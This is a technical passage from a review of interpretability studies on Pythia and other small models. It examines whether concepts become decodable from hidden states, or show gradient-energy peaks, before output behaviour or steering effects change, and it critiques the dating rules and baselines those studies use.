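With the half-area rule, energy comes first for only a third of the tasks. The contrast is greatest for token frequency. In the median layer of the smaller model, energy first peaked at about a third of the step count at which decodability improved fastest, but reached its highest value at about 176 times that step count.

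Dating energy by its first peak and decodability by its steepest rise biases the comparison towards an early date for energy when the curves have several bursts. Suppose a concept's energy peaks at steps 64 and 512, and the probe improves each time, but slightly more the second time. The first-peak rule dates energy to step 64, while the steepest-rise rule dates decodability to about step 362, midway in log time between the checkpoints at 256 and 512. Energy then appears to lead by a factor of more than five, even though the probe improved with each burst of energy. About 45 per cent of the layer curves in both models have more than one peak.

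When the energy curve has only one peak, the comparison works the other way, because a curve peaks after its own steepest rise. Parts of speech had a single peak in every layer of both models and are the clearest case in which energy did not come first. Syntactic relations also had a single peak in most layers, and their energy led decodability only slightly in the smaller model and coincided with it in the larger one. Multiple peaks can't explain every lead, though. Bigram association (how much more often two tokens occur together than their frequencies predict) had a single peak in 79 per cent of layers in the smaller model, and its energy still came first by a factor of about seven.

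Noise can also produce early peaks. A random subspace rarely captures exactly its average share, and the standard deviation of its log ratio is roughly

$$\sigma_0 \approx \frac{1}{\ln 2}\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}\left(\frac{1}{r}-\frac{1}{d}\right)}, \qquad r = \frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,G)^2}{\mathrm{tr}(G^2)}$$

where $r$ is the effective number of directions that hold the gradient energy. In the smaller model $r$ is about 85 out of 1,024, so $\sigma_0$ is about 0.05 for the 15-dimensional subspace for parts of speech and 0.21 for the single direction of a word statistic. Verb meanings have eight directions and a $\sigma_0$ of about 0.08, while their median Concept Energy from step 64 onwards was only 0.10. The largest lead in the smaller model thus belongs to a concept whose energy is hardly larger than the noise.

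The rule for a clear peak offers only partial protection. Wang and colleagues rescale each layer's positive energy to run from 0 to 1. A peak qualifies if it stands at least 0.25 above the valleys on both sides, or at least 0.75 above one and 0.05 above the other. Rescaling magnifies the fluctuations in a weak curve, so a random bump can qualify. If a curve were only independent noise, each checkpoint would have a one-in-three chance of exceeding both its neighbours, and the first bump would usually come within the first few checkpoints. The rule also ignores a maximum at the last checkpoint, so energy still rising at the end of training cannot produce a late date.

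The half-area rule has the opposite bias, because energy that stays slightly positive long after an early peak adds area and moves the date later. Both alternative rules are biased, but if energy generally led decodability, that lead should have held up better under them. The evidence better supports an early burst of energy for many concepts than a fixed order between energy and decodability.

Dating both curves by similar rules would make the comparison fairer. For example, if energy reflected the rate at which a model learns a concept, half the accumulated energy would correspond to half the probe's total rise. Wang and colleagues don't report this comparison.

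They checked whether using the same probe for both dates created the result. They fitted part-of-speech probes on two separate halves of the sentences, took the energy date from one half and the decodability date from the other, and found that the two dates still coincided. But the dates for parts of speech had also coincided with a shared probe, so the test doesn't show whether the leads found for other concepts would remain with separate probes.

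Other gradient measures have had mixed results as early signals. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained small transformers on tasks such as sorting and addition. The effective rank of the gradients changed before the model acquired the task in only 38 per cent of cases. A related measure, gradient covariance rank, always changed first for hard tasks in the smallest model, but was too noisy for reliable monitoring.

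### Subject–verb agreement

Wang and colleagues compared energy and decodability with behaviour for subject–verb agreement in the 410-million-parameter model. They fitted a probe to predict from the hidden state just before the verb whether the verb would be singular or plural. They measured behaviour by the model's average accuracy on BLiMP's six kinds of agreement test.

| Event | Date (step) |
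|---|---|
| Steepest rise in decodability | 297 |
| First clear peak in Concept Energy | 357 |
| Steepest rise in BLiMP accuracy | 1,414 |

The dates for Concept Energy and decodability differ by a factor of only 1.2, so they count as simultaneous. Both precede the behavioural date by about two checkpoint intervals. Concept Energy therefore gave no earlier warning of the change in behaviour than the probe did. The behavioural date is the midpoint in log time between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and it can't be narrowed further because Pythia has no public checkpoints between them.

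The probe and the behavioural test also used different sentences. The probe's sentences came from Wikipedia and had one to four nouns between subject and verb, all opposite in number to the subject. In "The keys to the cabinet", for example, the last noun is singular but the verb must be plural. A probe could therefore do well by reversing the number of the last noun. A classifier that saw only the last word before the verb scored 0.847, compared with 0.669 for always guessing the more common verb form. The probe reached 0.93 after roughly 1,000 steps, so its fastest improvement, around step 297, may partly reflect this cue. BLiMP sentences such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" lack this cue.

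Behaviour may also start to change before it improves fastest. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) tested ten training runs at each of several Pythia sizes, up to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy on agreement started to rise between steps 256 and 512, about when the probe was improving fastest.

The average combined rises in accuracy on some kinds of sentence with falls on others. At first the models nearly always preferred "is" to "are", whatever the subject. Between about steps 128 and 512, accuracy rose sharply for plural subjects, except when a singular noun came between subject and verb, and it fell for singular subjects followed by a plural noun. The models were apparently matching the verb to the nearest noun. Accuracy did not improve on all kinds of sentence until later. The models' output was therefore sensitive to grammatical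 number well before the verb reliably agreed with the subject.

A stricter test supports the later date for reliable agreement. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) also tested ten runs of the 410-million-parameter model, but counted an item as correct only if the model chose the right verb for both the singular and the plural subject. No run reached 2 per cent by step 512, but the median was 96.9 per cent at step 2,000. Similarly, He and colleagues conclude that a model's hidden states can encode more than its outputs show, and that this lag is largest early in training. There is therefore fairly good evidence that decodability comes before reliable agreement, although the nearly fivefold gap between steps 297 and 1,414 depends on the sentences and the dating rule.

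Wang and colleagues compared loss gradients, decodability and behaviour only in the smaller of their two models, so it is less clear whether the timing would differ in a larger one. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that Pythia models of every size tended to develop abilities after the same number of tokens on several tasks, including agreement. Most of Wang and colleagues' 12 probing tasks have no matching behavioural test, so the agreement result can't be generalised to the others.

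### Word statistics that stay decodable

The team's other behavioural comparison uses n-gram statistics, which measure how often short sequences of tokens occur. A unigram model predicts each token from its overall frequency, a bigram model also uses the previous token, and a trigram model uses the previous two. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that language models' predictions first move towards the unigram frequencies and then away from them. Chang and Tu (2023) similarly describe early n-gram learning followed by gradual refinement of predictions for rarer sequences in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*.

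Wang and colleagues measured how far the model's predictions $p$ were from an n-gram model's predictions $q$ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_x q(x)\log_2\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

The sum runs over all possible next tokens $x$ and is zero if the two sets of predictions are identical. They took the checkpoint with the smallest average divergence as the behavioural date.

The output was closest to the unigram frequencies at step 256 in the smaller model and step 128 in the larger one. It then diverged from them, but token frequency remained highly decodable. At the end of training, the probe on the best layer still had an $R^2$ of 0.89 in both models. A model can therefore keep information about frequency while its predictions depend less on frequency alone.

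A high score for a bigram statistic says less than it seems to, because part of that statistic is simply token frequency:

$$\log p(x_t \mid x_{t-1}) = \log p(x_t) + \mathrm{PMI}(x_t; x_{t-1})$$

The last term, pointwise mutual information, is the bigram association described earlier. In the larger model, the best probe's final $R^2$ was 0.82 for the full bigram statistic but 0.63 for the association alone. For trigrams, the values were 0.76 and 0.18. Much of the trigram information that stays decodable may therefore come from simpler statistics.

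The first energy peak came before the smallest divergence for unigrams, bigrams and trigrams in both models. However, the smallest divergence marks the end of the model's approach to n-gram predictions, so any energy peak during that approach would count as earlier. The unigram dates also depend mainly on the shallower layers. In deep layers, energy for token frequency had almost no early peak and rose only in the middle or late part of training, and two layers of the larger model had no qualifying peak.

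The probe and the output also concern different tokens. The divergence describes the model's prediction of the next token, but an $R^2$ of 0.89 is plausible only if the probe estimates the frequency of the token the model has just read, because the next token is usually far too uncertain. A model could represent the current token's frequency at every stage of training, whether or not it predicts the next token from overall frequency.

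## Decodable information that the model's output does not show

A probe can sometimes recover the right answer from a model's hidden states at a checkpoint where the model still answers wrongly. A higher score for the probe than for the model isn't enough to show that the model learns the answer before it learns to give it, because researchers often score the two differently, and only the probe was trained on labelled examples of the task.

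### Eight small tasks

Billa reports the widest set of such gaps, and Ravulapalli and Chadha cite the study as evidence that information becomes decodable before the model's behaviour shows it. Billa trained transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks at once. Billa counted a task as acquired at the first of three successive checkpoints where the model got at least half of the answers completely right.

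For the five smaller sizes, Billa also fitted linear probes to the last layer to predict each correct character of the answer. At the last checkpoint before acquisition, the scores on the medium difficulty level had these ranges across the five sizes:

| Task | Model, whole answers right | Probe, characters right |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a list | 0.00–0.47 | 0.76–0.96 |
| Reverse a list | 0.00–0.29 | 0.70–0.92 |
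| Compare two numbers | 0.00–0.49 | 0.94–0.97 |
| Parity of a string of bits | 0.42–0.49 | 0.87–0.94 |
| Sort a list | 0.31–0.50 | 0.98–0.99 |
| Add | 0.29–0.49 | 0.75–0.84 |
| Find a remainder | 0.46–0.50 | 0.79–0.82 |
| Multiply | 0.44–0.49 | 0.76–0.81 |

The probe scored higher than the model in all 40 comparisons, by between 0.30 and 0.97. But as Billa points out, the probe's column measures accuracy per character, while the model's measures accuracy on whole answers. A model that gets each character right with probability $a$, independently of the others, gets a whole answer of $m$ characters right with probability $a^m$. In the smallest model, the addition probe scored 0.75 per character, which corresponds to 0.56 for a two-digit sum and 0.42 for a three-digit one. The model scored 0.43, so most of its gap with the probe comes from the difference in scoring. The gap for remainders is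 harder to explain this way, because most of the answers have only one digit.

Spelling inflates the scores on two other tasks. The answer to a parity question is "ODD" or "EVEN", spelled one character at a time. If the hidden states come from runs in which the model receives the correct earlier characters, as is usual, only the first letter is uncertain. A probe that guesses the first letter and completes the spelling correctly gets six of every seven characters right, or 0.86, without any information about parity. The lowest probe score for parity in the table is 0.87. The model's own scores of 0.42 to 0.49 are also close to what guessing would give, so the acquisition threshold of 0.50 barely distinguishes skill from guessing on this task.

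The largest gap, 0.97, is on the number-comparison task for the 25-million-parameter model. That model acquired the task at step 100, and Billa saved checkpoints every 100 steps, so the last checkpoint before acquisition was step 0. The probe therefore scored 0.97 on a model with random weights. Billa attributes such high initial scores to the probe's own ability to learn the task from structured inputs.

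The table also can't show how long the probe was ahead, since each comparison comes from a checkpoint just 100 steps before acquisition. The model's output had often started to change much earlier. When the average log-probability of the correct answer had completed half of its total rise, the model typically got only 0 to 15 per cent of answers right. Accuracy reached 50 per cent 3 to 15 times later in training. A probe can therefore be ahead of the model's accuracy without being ahead of its output probabilities.

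### Answers already present in the input

Gomezjurado (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, studied a task with a much longer apparent gap between decodability and correct output. The model's encoder read the base-8 digits of a number $n$, and its decoder had to write $n/2$ if $n$ was even and $3n+1$ if it was odd. By step 2,000, a probe on the encoder distinguished odd from even numbers with 99.7 per cent accuracy, but the model got only 38 per cent of the answers right. Its accuracy did not jump until about step 44,000.

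Whether a base-8 number is odd depends only on its last digit, so a probe can decode parity from any network that preserves this digit. In a revised version of the paper, Gomezjurado fitted the same classifiers to the raw digits and to an encoder with random weights. Both gave perfect scores for the remainder after division by 16, which determines parity. Training had added nothing to the probe's score, and the apparent lead of 42,000 steps reflected only information already in the input.

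The first digit of the correct answer is a better target because it depends on several input digits. Probe accuracy was 0.607 from the raw digits, 0.852 from the random encoder, 0.939 from the encoder at step 2,000 and 0.995 at step 160,000. Training had therefore improved the encoder by step 2,000, well before the model's own accuracy jumped, but the gain over the random encoder was only about 9 points.

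Gomezjurado also tested how useful the early encoder was by freezing the encoder at several checkpoints and training a new decoder on each for 1,000 steps. Accuracy was 0.30 with the encoder from step 2,000, 0.60 with the one from step 50,000 and 0.94 with the one from step 500,000. This was a single run, but it suggests that the encoder still had much to learn after parity had become decodable, so a slow decoder can't account for the whole delay.

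### In-context binding

In a binding task, the prompt pairs names with items and then asks which item goes with one of the names. The prompts in *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) list eight pairs of a noun and an action word. For example, a prompt might pair "printer" with "clean" and "garden" with "water". Each prompt then has 64 random tokens and ends with a query such as "The task for printer is:". The team drew new pairs for every prompt, so neither the noun alone nor anything the model remembers from its training data gives a clue to the answer.

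The model's answer counts as right if it gives the correct word the highest score among 25 possible action words. Random guessing would be right 4 per cent of the time among all 25 words and 12.5 per cent of the time among the eight words in the prompt. The team used the second, stricter baseline, $1/K$ for a prompt with $K$ pairs.

Of the 16 finished models tested first, two made too few errors for a reliable estimate. On the prompts that each of the other 14 answered wrongly, the probe's accuracy was on average 0.196 above the baseline. Accuracy varied widely between models. It was 0.65 for OPT-1.3B but at or below the baseline for the weakest models.

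A probe might do this well by detecting which action words appear in the prompt, or which comes last. To check, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept the list of pairs fixed and asked about each of the eight nouns in turn. A probe that did not use the query would give the same answer every time and be right once in eight. The probes beat this rate on 15 of the 16 models, by 0.371 on average, so they were decoding the item paired with the queried noun.

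Ravulapalli and Chadha then tracked probe accuracy over Pythia's training, using six pairs per prompt, which gives a baseline of 0.167. The table gives the rank correlation between probe accuracy and training step, which is 1 if accuracy rises from each checkpoint to the next.

| Pythia size | Checkpoints | Rank correlation with training step |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 9 | −0.24 |
| 410 million | 10 | 0.47 |
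| 1 billion | 14 | 0.89 |
| 1.4 billion | 7 | 1.00 |
| 6.9 billion | 7 | 0.96 |

In the three larger models, accuracy rose well above the baseline and ended between 0.65 and 0.71. In the two smaller models, it showed no significant trend and ended near the baseline. Probing the middle layer probably doesn't explain this, because another analysis of the 410-million-parameter model found accuracy between 0.058 and 0.150 throughout training. The pairing may be missing from the smaller models' hidden states, or encoded in a form that a linear probe can't decode.

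For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also divided the wrong answers by two tests. One was whether the probe's top choice was correct. The other was whether the model gave the correct word at least one-sixth of the probability it assigned to the six words in the prompt. Each column covers 400 prompts:

| Wrong answers | Step 1,000 | Step 8,000 | Step 32,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
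| Probe right, model score at least 1/6 | 11 | 10 | 22 | 78 |
| Probe right, model score lower | 64 | 64 | 134 | 147 |
| Probe wrong, model score at least 1/6 | 34 | 37 | 24 | 7 |
| Probe wrong, model score lower | 221 | 210 | 126 | 40 |
| Total | 330 | 321 | 306 | 272 |

At step 1,000, the probe was right on 23 per cent of the model's errors, not far above the baseline. By the end of training, it was right on 83 per cent of them, while the model's accuracy had risen only from 17.5 to 32 per cent. In most of these late errors, the model also gave the correct word a low score, which might suggest that the information was in the hidden states but never reached the output.

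### A trained probe against an untrained output

The main objection is that this comparison favours the probe. The experimenter fits the probe to labelled examples of the binding task, whereas the model's output scores come only from training on ordinary text, so they may favour some action words regardless of the prompt. A probe could learn to correct for this bias, but taking the model's top choice leaves it in place.

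Ravulapalli and Chadha make the point with a small counterexample. Let the correct answer $Z$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the final hidden state simply equal $Z$. The model gives the two candidates the scores $0$ and $Z-2$:

| Correct answer $Z$ | Hidden state | Score for 0 | Score for 1 | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The model always chooses 0, so it is wrong whenever $Z$ is 1. A probe on the hidden state identifies $Z$ correctly in all of these cases, but the model's second output score also identifies $Z$ perfectly, since it is −2 when $Z$ is 0 and −1 when $Z$ is 1. Adding 1.5 to that score would correct every error without using the hidden state, so the probe's success doesn't show that the output lacks information about $Z$.

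Softmax turns the second score into a probability of 0.12 when $Z$ is 0 and 0.27 when $Z$ is 1. Both are below the 0.5 that guessing would give, so every error in the counterexample would count as "probe right, model score lower". The 147 late errors in this group therefore don't show that the scores lacked the answer.

Conditional entropy, written $H(Z \mid X)$, expresses the objection more generally. It is the average uncertainty about $Z$, in bits, that remains once $X$ is known. The model computes its candidate scores $S$ from its final hidden state $R$, and its top choice $\hat Z$ from those scores. Each step can lose information about $Z$ but can't add any:

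$$H(Z \mid R) \le H(Z \mid S) \le H(Z \mid \hat Z)$$

In the counterexample these values are 0, 0 and 1 bit, so all the loss comes from reducing the scores to a single choice. A comparison between a probe and the model's top choice covers both steps. Showing that the scores lack information would require comparing $R$ with $S$.

Ravulapalli and Chadha's results on Python programs give the objection some practical support. They asked six models to track a variable's value through a program. When a model predicted the wrong value, a probe often recovered the right one, at 5.8 to 9.3 times the baseline rate. The value the probe recovered was the model's second-ranked prediction in 29 to 41 per cent of cases, and the probe did not do better than the model's own scores on any of the six models.

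### Comparing decoders on equal terms

Ravulapalli and Chadha ran the fairer comparison for binding at two checkpoints of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. They fitted one linear decoder to the final hidden state and another to the scores of the 25 candidate words, using the same prompts and labels for both. The test prompts were worded differently from the fitting prompts. They compared the decoders by log loss, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the decoder assigns to the correct word.

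| Step | Model's errors | Log loss, scores minus hidden state | 95% interval | Accuracy from hidden state | Accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 232 | −1.811 | −2.053 to −1.564 | 0.047 | 0.026 |
| 143,000 | 193 | −0.007 | −0.179 to 0.162 | 0.140 | 0.181 |

A negative difference means that the decoder using the scores did better. At the late checkpoint, the two decoders did about equally well on the model's errors, so the hidden state had no detectable advantage. On all 250 test prompts, the difference was 0.096 in favour of the hidden state, but the interval for this difference also includes zero.

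In the early result, the decoder on the hidden state probably had a higher loss because it overfit. It had only 20 examples per word, and its input was 2,048 numbers, compared with 25 for the decoder on the scores. The scores can't have contained more information than the hidden state, because each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final hidden state. With enough examples, a linear decoder on the hidden state could therefore reproduce any linear decoder on the scores. Both decoders were about as accurate as guessing among the 25 words.

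Even the late result is weak evidence that the output scores contain everything the hidden state does. The comparison covers one model and one test wording, and it didn't reproduce the large gap it was meant to explain. Both decoders were right on less than a fifth of the model's errors, whereas the earlier probe had been right on 83 per cent. The difference may come from the new wording, the small number of examples or the choice of layer. Accuracy in this model's final layer was up to 0.317 lower than in the best layer, which puts a decoder restricted to the final state at a disadvantage. The comparison does show that a gap between a probe and the model's top choice isn't enough to prove that the output scores have lost information.

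The raw scores for the same prompts also show some progress. Among the model's errors, the correct word came second in 12 of 232 cases at step 1,000 and in 43 of 193 at the end of training. The median gap between the winning word's score and the correct word's fell from 2.935 to 1.629, which means the winning word went from being about 19 times as likely as the correct one to about five times as likely.

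### An output matrix that is still learning

He and colleagues found a reason why a model's output might lag behind its hidden states. With $h$ for the final hidden state and $w$ for a word's row in the unembedding matrix, the model's preference for "are" over "is" is

$$m = h \cdot (w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}})$$

and it chooses "are" if $m$ is positive. Training changes both $h$ and the rows, so a model can start to choose the right verb because either of them has improved.

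One experiment combined the hidden state from one checkpoint with the unembedding matrix from another. At step 1,000, the billion-parameter Pythia model gives "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Applying the final checkpoint's matrix to the same hidden state makes "are" more probable. So the hidden state already contained information that could produce the right verb, but the model's matrix at that step didn't use it that way.

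They also tested the explanation by training small models of 31 million parameters that differed only in how fast the unembedding matrix learned. Its learning rate was a quarter of the normal rate, the normal rate, or four times the normal rate. With a higher rate, the outputs caught up with the probes sooner, and the final loss hardly changed. This is better evidence than a comparison of published checkpoints because the team changed the suspected cause. They trained each model only once, but the result suggests that how long a lag lasts can depend on a training setting as well as on the concept.

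However, the agreement test may have the same problem as the counterexample. If the early preference for "is" that Michaelov and Arnett found was weaker after plural subjects, moving the cut-off for $m$ away from zero would be enough to recover the subject's number from the two scores. The test can't detect this because it only checks whether $m$ is positive.

### Errors as a changing sample

The set of errors also changes as the model learns, which complicates a curve of probe accuracy on those errors. Lam-Muir (2026), in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, encountered this problem with a 30-million-parameter model that learned to follow chains of relations between invented entities. A three-step question, such as one asking for the neighbour of the teacher of someone's friend, had 40 possible answers.

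The probe used only questions that the model hadn't yet answered correctly. In the version with English-like sentences, it predicted the eventual answer with an accuracy of 0.056, compared with 0.025 for both guessing and the untrained baseline, and 0.048 for a baseline that used only how often each answer occurred. In the version with abstract symbols, the probe scored 0.102, while the untrained and answer-frequency baselines both scored 0.046. So there was a weak signal before the model could answer correctly, mainly in the symbolic version.

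Lam-Muir planned to plot the probe's accuracy on questions the model gets wrong across training, but dropped the plan because questions leave the sample once the model answers them correctly. Suppose, for example, that at every checkpoint a probe is right on 80 per cent of easy questions and 20 per cent of hard ones. At first the model fails on 100 of each, so the probe's accuracy on the model's errors is 50 per cent. Later the model learns 80 of the easy questions, regardless of whether the probe was right on them. The remaining errors are 20 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and the probe is right on 36 of these 120, or 30 per cent. Its accuracy has fallen by 20 points although what it can decode has not changed. If the model had learned the hard questions first, the accuracy would have risen.

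One remedy is to follow a fixed set of questions that the model fails throughout the period. Lam-Muir checked beforehand whether such a set existed, requiring at least two questions for each of the 40 answers. None of the 136 possible pairs of checkpoints qualified, even neighbouring ones, and no question remained in the sample for the whole stage. Lam-Muir therefore reported that the design couldn't test whether the signal grew.

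If the same 400 prompts were used at steps 1,000 and 143,000, which the saved files don't confirm, a change in which prompts Pythia got wrong can't explain the whole rise in decodability on its binding errors. At step 143,000, the probe was right on 225 of the model's errors. The model had answered only 70 prompts correctly at step 1,000, so at least 155 of those 225 were errors at both steps. The probe was right on only 75 errors at step 1,000, so it went from wrong to right on at least 80 prompts that the model failed both times. This supports a real increase in decodability, but it doesn't show that the increase came before any change in the model's scores.

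### What a sound test of a lag would need

The most direct test did not establish a lag for binding. Ravulapalli and Chadha wrote a second implementation that used the same prompts for the probe and the model's output at every public checkpoint of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, with the probe's layer fixed in advance. Probe accuracy rose from 0.261 to 0.972, while the model's accuracy reached only 0.610. But the estimated lag between the two onsets was a factor of 1.15 in training steps, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.63, which includes 1 (no lag). The probe was already above the baseline at the first checkpoint, so its onset is left-censored. The two curves differ in height and slope, but this doesn't show that one started before the other.

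A better test would date three curves on the same prompts: a probe on the hidden states, a decoder fitted to the model's output scores, and the model's own top choice. The total lag then splits into two parts:

$$t_{\text{choice}} - t_{\text{state}} = (t_{\text{scores}} - t_{\text{state}}) + (t_{\text{choice}} - t_{\text{scores}})$$

If the first part is positive, the answer was linearly decodable from the hidden states before it was decodable from the output scores. If only the second part is positive, the answer was already decodable from the output scores, but the model ranked another candidate higher.

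The experiment would also need to meet several conditions:

- The researcher chooses the prompts before seeing the model's answers and keeps them all at every checkpoint, whether the model gets them right or wrong.
- All three curves use the same set of possible answers and the same unit of scoring, such as whole answers or single characters.
- The two fitted decoders get the same labels and enough examples to work on new wordings. They also have to reproduce the original gap between the probe and the model's top choice, because two decoders that both fail can't show where information was lost.
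- The same onset rule applies to all three curves, and the researcher calculates an interval for the lag itself.
- As with any onset date, the measurement needs an untrained baseline, a lexical floor, early checkpoints and several training runs.

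## When a decodable direction begins to affect output

Steering a model along a probe's direction shows whether that direction affects the output. By repeating this at many checkpoints, researchers can find when the effect first appears and compare that with when the concept becomes decodable and when the model's ordinary answers improve.

### How a steering test works

Let $h$ be a hidden state and $\hat w$ a direction scaled to length 1. The experimenter replaces $h$ with

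$$h' = h + \lambda \hat w$$

and lets the remaining layers run as usual. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the push. Xun measures the output by the answer score

$$s = z_{t^*} - \max_{t \ne t^*} z_t$$

where $z_t$ is the model's score for token $t$ before the softmax and $t^*$ is the right answer. The steering effect $e$ is the average change in $s$ over many prompts.

A large enough push in any direction disturbs the output, so the test needs a control. Xun repeats the edit at the same layer with random directions of the same length, and reports

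$$z_e = \frac{e - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the random effects. If those effects follow a bell curve, a direction with no special role gives a value beyond ±2 about 5 per cent of the time.

Random directions are a lenient control because they mostly have little overlap with the directions that later layers respond to. In 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any given one typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{2048} \approx 0.02$. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) added stricter controls of equal length. In a Llama model, the steering vector for a task had a normalised effect of 0.824, while four comparison directions had effects between −0.316 and 0.085. In a Qwen model, the task's own vector had an effect of 0.544, but three other structured directions had effects of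 0.612 to 0.665. A random direction had an effect of 0.175, so with that control alone the Qwen effect would have seemed specific to the task.

A direction that is good for decoding can also be useless for steering. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, $h_1 = c + n$ and $h_2 = n$, where $c$ is the concept (+1 or −1) and $n$ is unrelated noise. A probe with weights $(1, -1)$ recovers $c$ perfectly, because $h_1 - h_2 = c$. Suppose the later layers depend on $h_1 + h_2 = c + 2n$. Their output depends on the concept, but a push along $(1, -1)$ raises one number and lowers the other equally, so the sum doesn't change. A push along $(2, 0)$, the difference between the average hidden states for $c = +1$ and $c = -1$, does change it. A steering test that uses the probe weights can therefore show no effect even if the model uses the concept.

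An experimenter can also delete a direction instead of adding one. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) removed a probe's direction from one layer, which changed the model's answer on 18.1 per cent of statements. Removing random features changed the answer on 0.7 per cent. Some probe directions clearly affect output, but it is harder to determine when in training they start to.

### Three measurements on six sizes of Pythia

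Xun tested this on the six sizes of Pythia and eight checkpoints described earlier, using four families of tasks. One family was a plain contrast between answer formats, and the others added distracting cues, a competing habit from training, or interference from a related but wrong pattern. For each of the 192 combinations of size, checkpoint and task family, Xun measured how well a probe decoded the target, how well the model's own answer score $s$ separated the same labels, and how much steering along the probe's direction changed $s$.

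The probes' AUROC was at least 0.990 everywhere, as the section on dating described. The AUROC of the model's own answer scores rose much more slowly in the four sizes with a full series:

| Step | 1 billion | 2.8 billion | 6.9 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.647 | 0.534 | 0.569 | 0.524 |
| 2,000 | 0.475 | 0.517 | 0.481 | 0.512 |
| 4,000 | 0.478 | 0.519 | 0.493 | 0.632 |
| 8,000 | 0.527 | 0.621 | 0.570 | 0.561 |
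| 16,000 | 0.583 | 0.687 | 0.775 | 0.662 |
| 32,000 | 0.607 | 0.791 | 0.875 | 0.752 |
| 64,000 | 0.665 | 0.857 | 0.877 | 0.815 |
| 143,000 | 0.711 | 0.968 | 0.896 | 0.909 |

Xun concludes that this improvement comes later in larger models, but the table provides little support for that conclusion. The 6.9-billion-parameter model passes 0.75 at step 16,000, the 2.8- and 12-billion-parameter models pass it at step 32,000, and the smallest of the four never does.

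Steering had almost no reliable effect. These are the values of $z_e$, combined over the four task families:

| Step | 160 million | 410 million | 1 billion | 2.8 billion | 6.9 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.59 | −0.83 | −1.81 | **−2.68** | −1.88 | −0.12 |
| 2,000 | −0.13 | **−2.65** | −0.57 | **−2.48** | −0.55 | **−2.43** |
| 4,000 | 0.17 | −0.07 | −0.67 | 0.00 | −0.36 | 0.63 |
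| 8,000 | −0.95 | 0.25 | 1.21 | −0.91 | 0.80 | **2.49** |
| 16,000 | 0.20 | −0.03 | 1.38 | 0.75 | −0.17 | −0.31 |
| 32,000 | 0.55 | 1.17 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| 64,000 | −0.16 | −0.79 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.51 | −0.06 |
| 143,000 | −0.60 | 1.22 | 0.97 | −0.56 | 0.45 | −0.56 |

In 43 of the 48 cells, the effect of steering was indistinguishable from that of a random push. In four of the other five, pushing towards the answer made it less likely. In the fifth, the largest model at step 8,000, it made the answer more likely, but this effect had vanished by step 16,000, and Xun draws no conclusion from it.

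The early cells show more of an effect than that count suggests. All 12 values at steps 1,000 and 2,000 are negative, with an average of −1.4. If the cells were independent, all 12 would have the same sign by chance about one time in 2,000. Early in training, the direction apparently shifted the output the wrong way. The 36 later cells average +0.27, and chance alone would produce an average at least that far from zero about one time in ten.

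### What the Pythia grid leaves open

Xun fixed two tests in advance, and both were indeterminate. The first was for whether the date of onset depends on model size. The estimated slope was 0.24, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.60 to 0.87. The second was for whether a set of milestones moved steadily with training at each size. Three of the six sizes showed a clear trend, which is short of a majority, and one of those three qualified only because its interval excluded zero by less than a hundred-billionth.

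The claim that decodability comes before causal effect therefore rests on the other analyses. In one of them, the probe milestone came first in all 11 cases. But Xun counts only cases whose milestones follow a set order, which may partly explain why all 11 agree. A repeat on two sizes of OLMo 2 showed the same pattern, but less strongly. Xun rates that result as weak because the plan required this rating for repeats on fewer than three sizes.

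The checkpoint grid also can't measure the lag between a concept becoming decodable and its direction affecting output. The grid has no checkpoint before step 1,000, so the probe's onset is left-censored. Steering never gained a lasting positive effect, so the end of the lag wasn't observed either. A direction that has no effect by the end of training might gain one later or never.

Xun explains the weak effects by comparing them with "headroom", the typical size of the hidden state's component along $\hat w$. In the largest model, headroom grew from 0.038 to 2.16 over training, but at the end of training a push of length 1 changed the answer score by only 0.108 per cent of the final headroom. Xun infers that the model encodes the variable more and more strongly while its later layers use it less and less. The percentage is hard to interpret because it divides a change in output score by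 a length in hidden-state space.

Hidden states may also have grown in every direction over training. Pythia's layers normalise each hidden state before using it, so adding a steering vector of length 1 has less effect when the hidden state is longer. The same vector would then have been relatively weaker at later checkpoints, just when one would expect steering to start working.

The measured effects are also close to the noise. In the largest model, the final effect works out to about 0.002, while a typical random push changed the score by 0.033. The largest effect on the grid was 0.016. Yet two cells for the largest model exceed ±2, which is puzzling unless random effects varied much less in those cells or the values come from stronger pushes.

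Xun acknowledges that a single push at a single site is a weak intervention, but chose it because the same simple edit applies at every model size and checkpoint. Xun also tried a fixed range of strengths and found flat responses in the cells with no effect. This makes it less likely that those cells showed no effect because the push was slightly too small, but it doesn't test other directions or layers.

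*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared methods of changing the output of Pythia models on grammatical tasks. Distributed alignment search outperformed the other methods, including directions from linear probes. It learns a direction by testing how well swapping the component along that direction between two sentences changes the output. Applying it to the billion-parameter Pythia model showed that the mechanisms for two difficult grammatical patterns formed in discrete stages during training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2026) identifies when features found by crosscoders become causally important.

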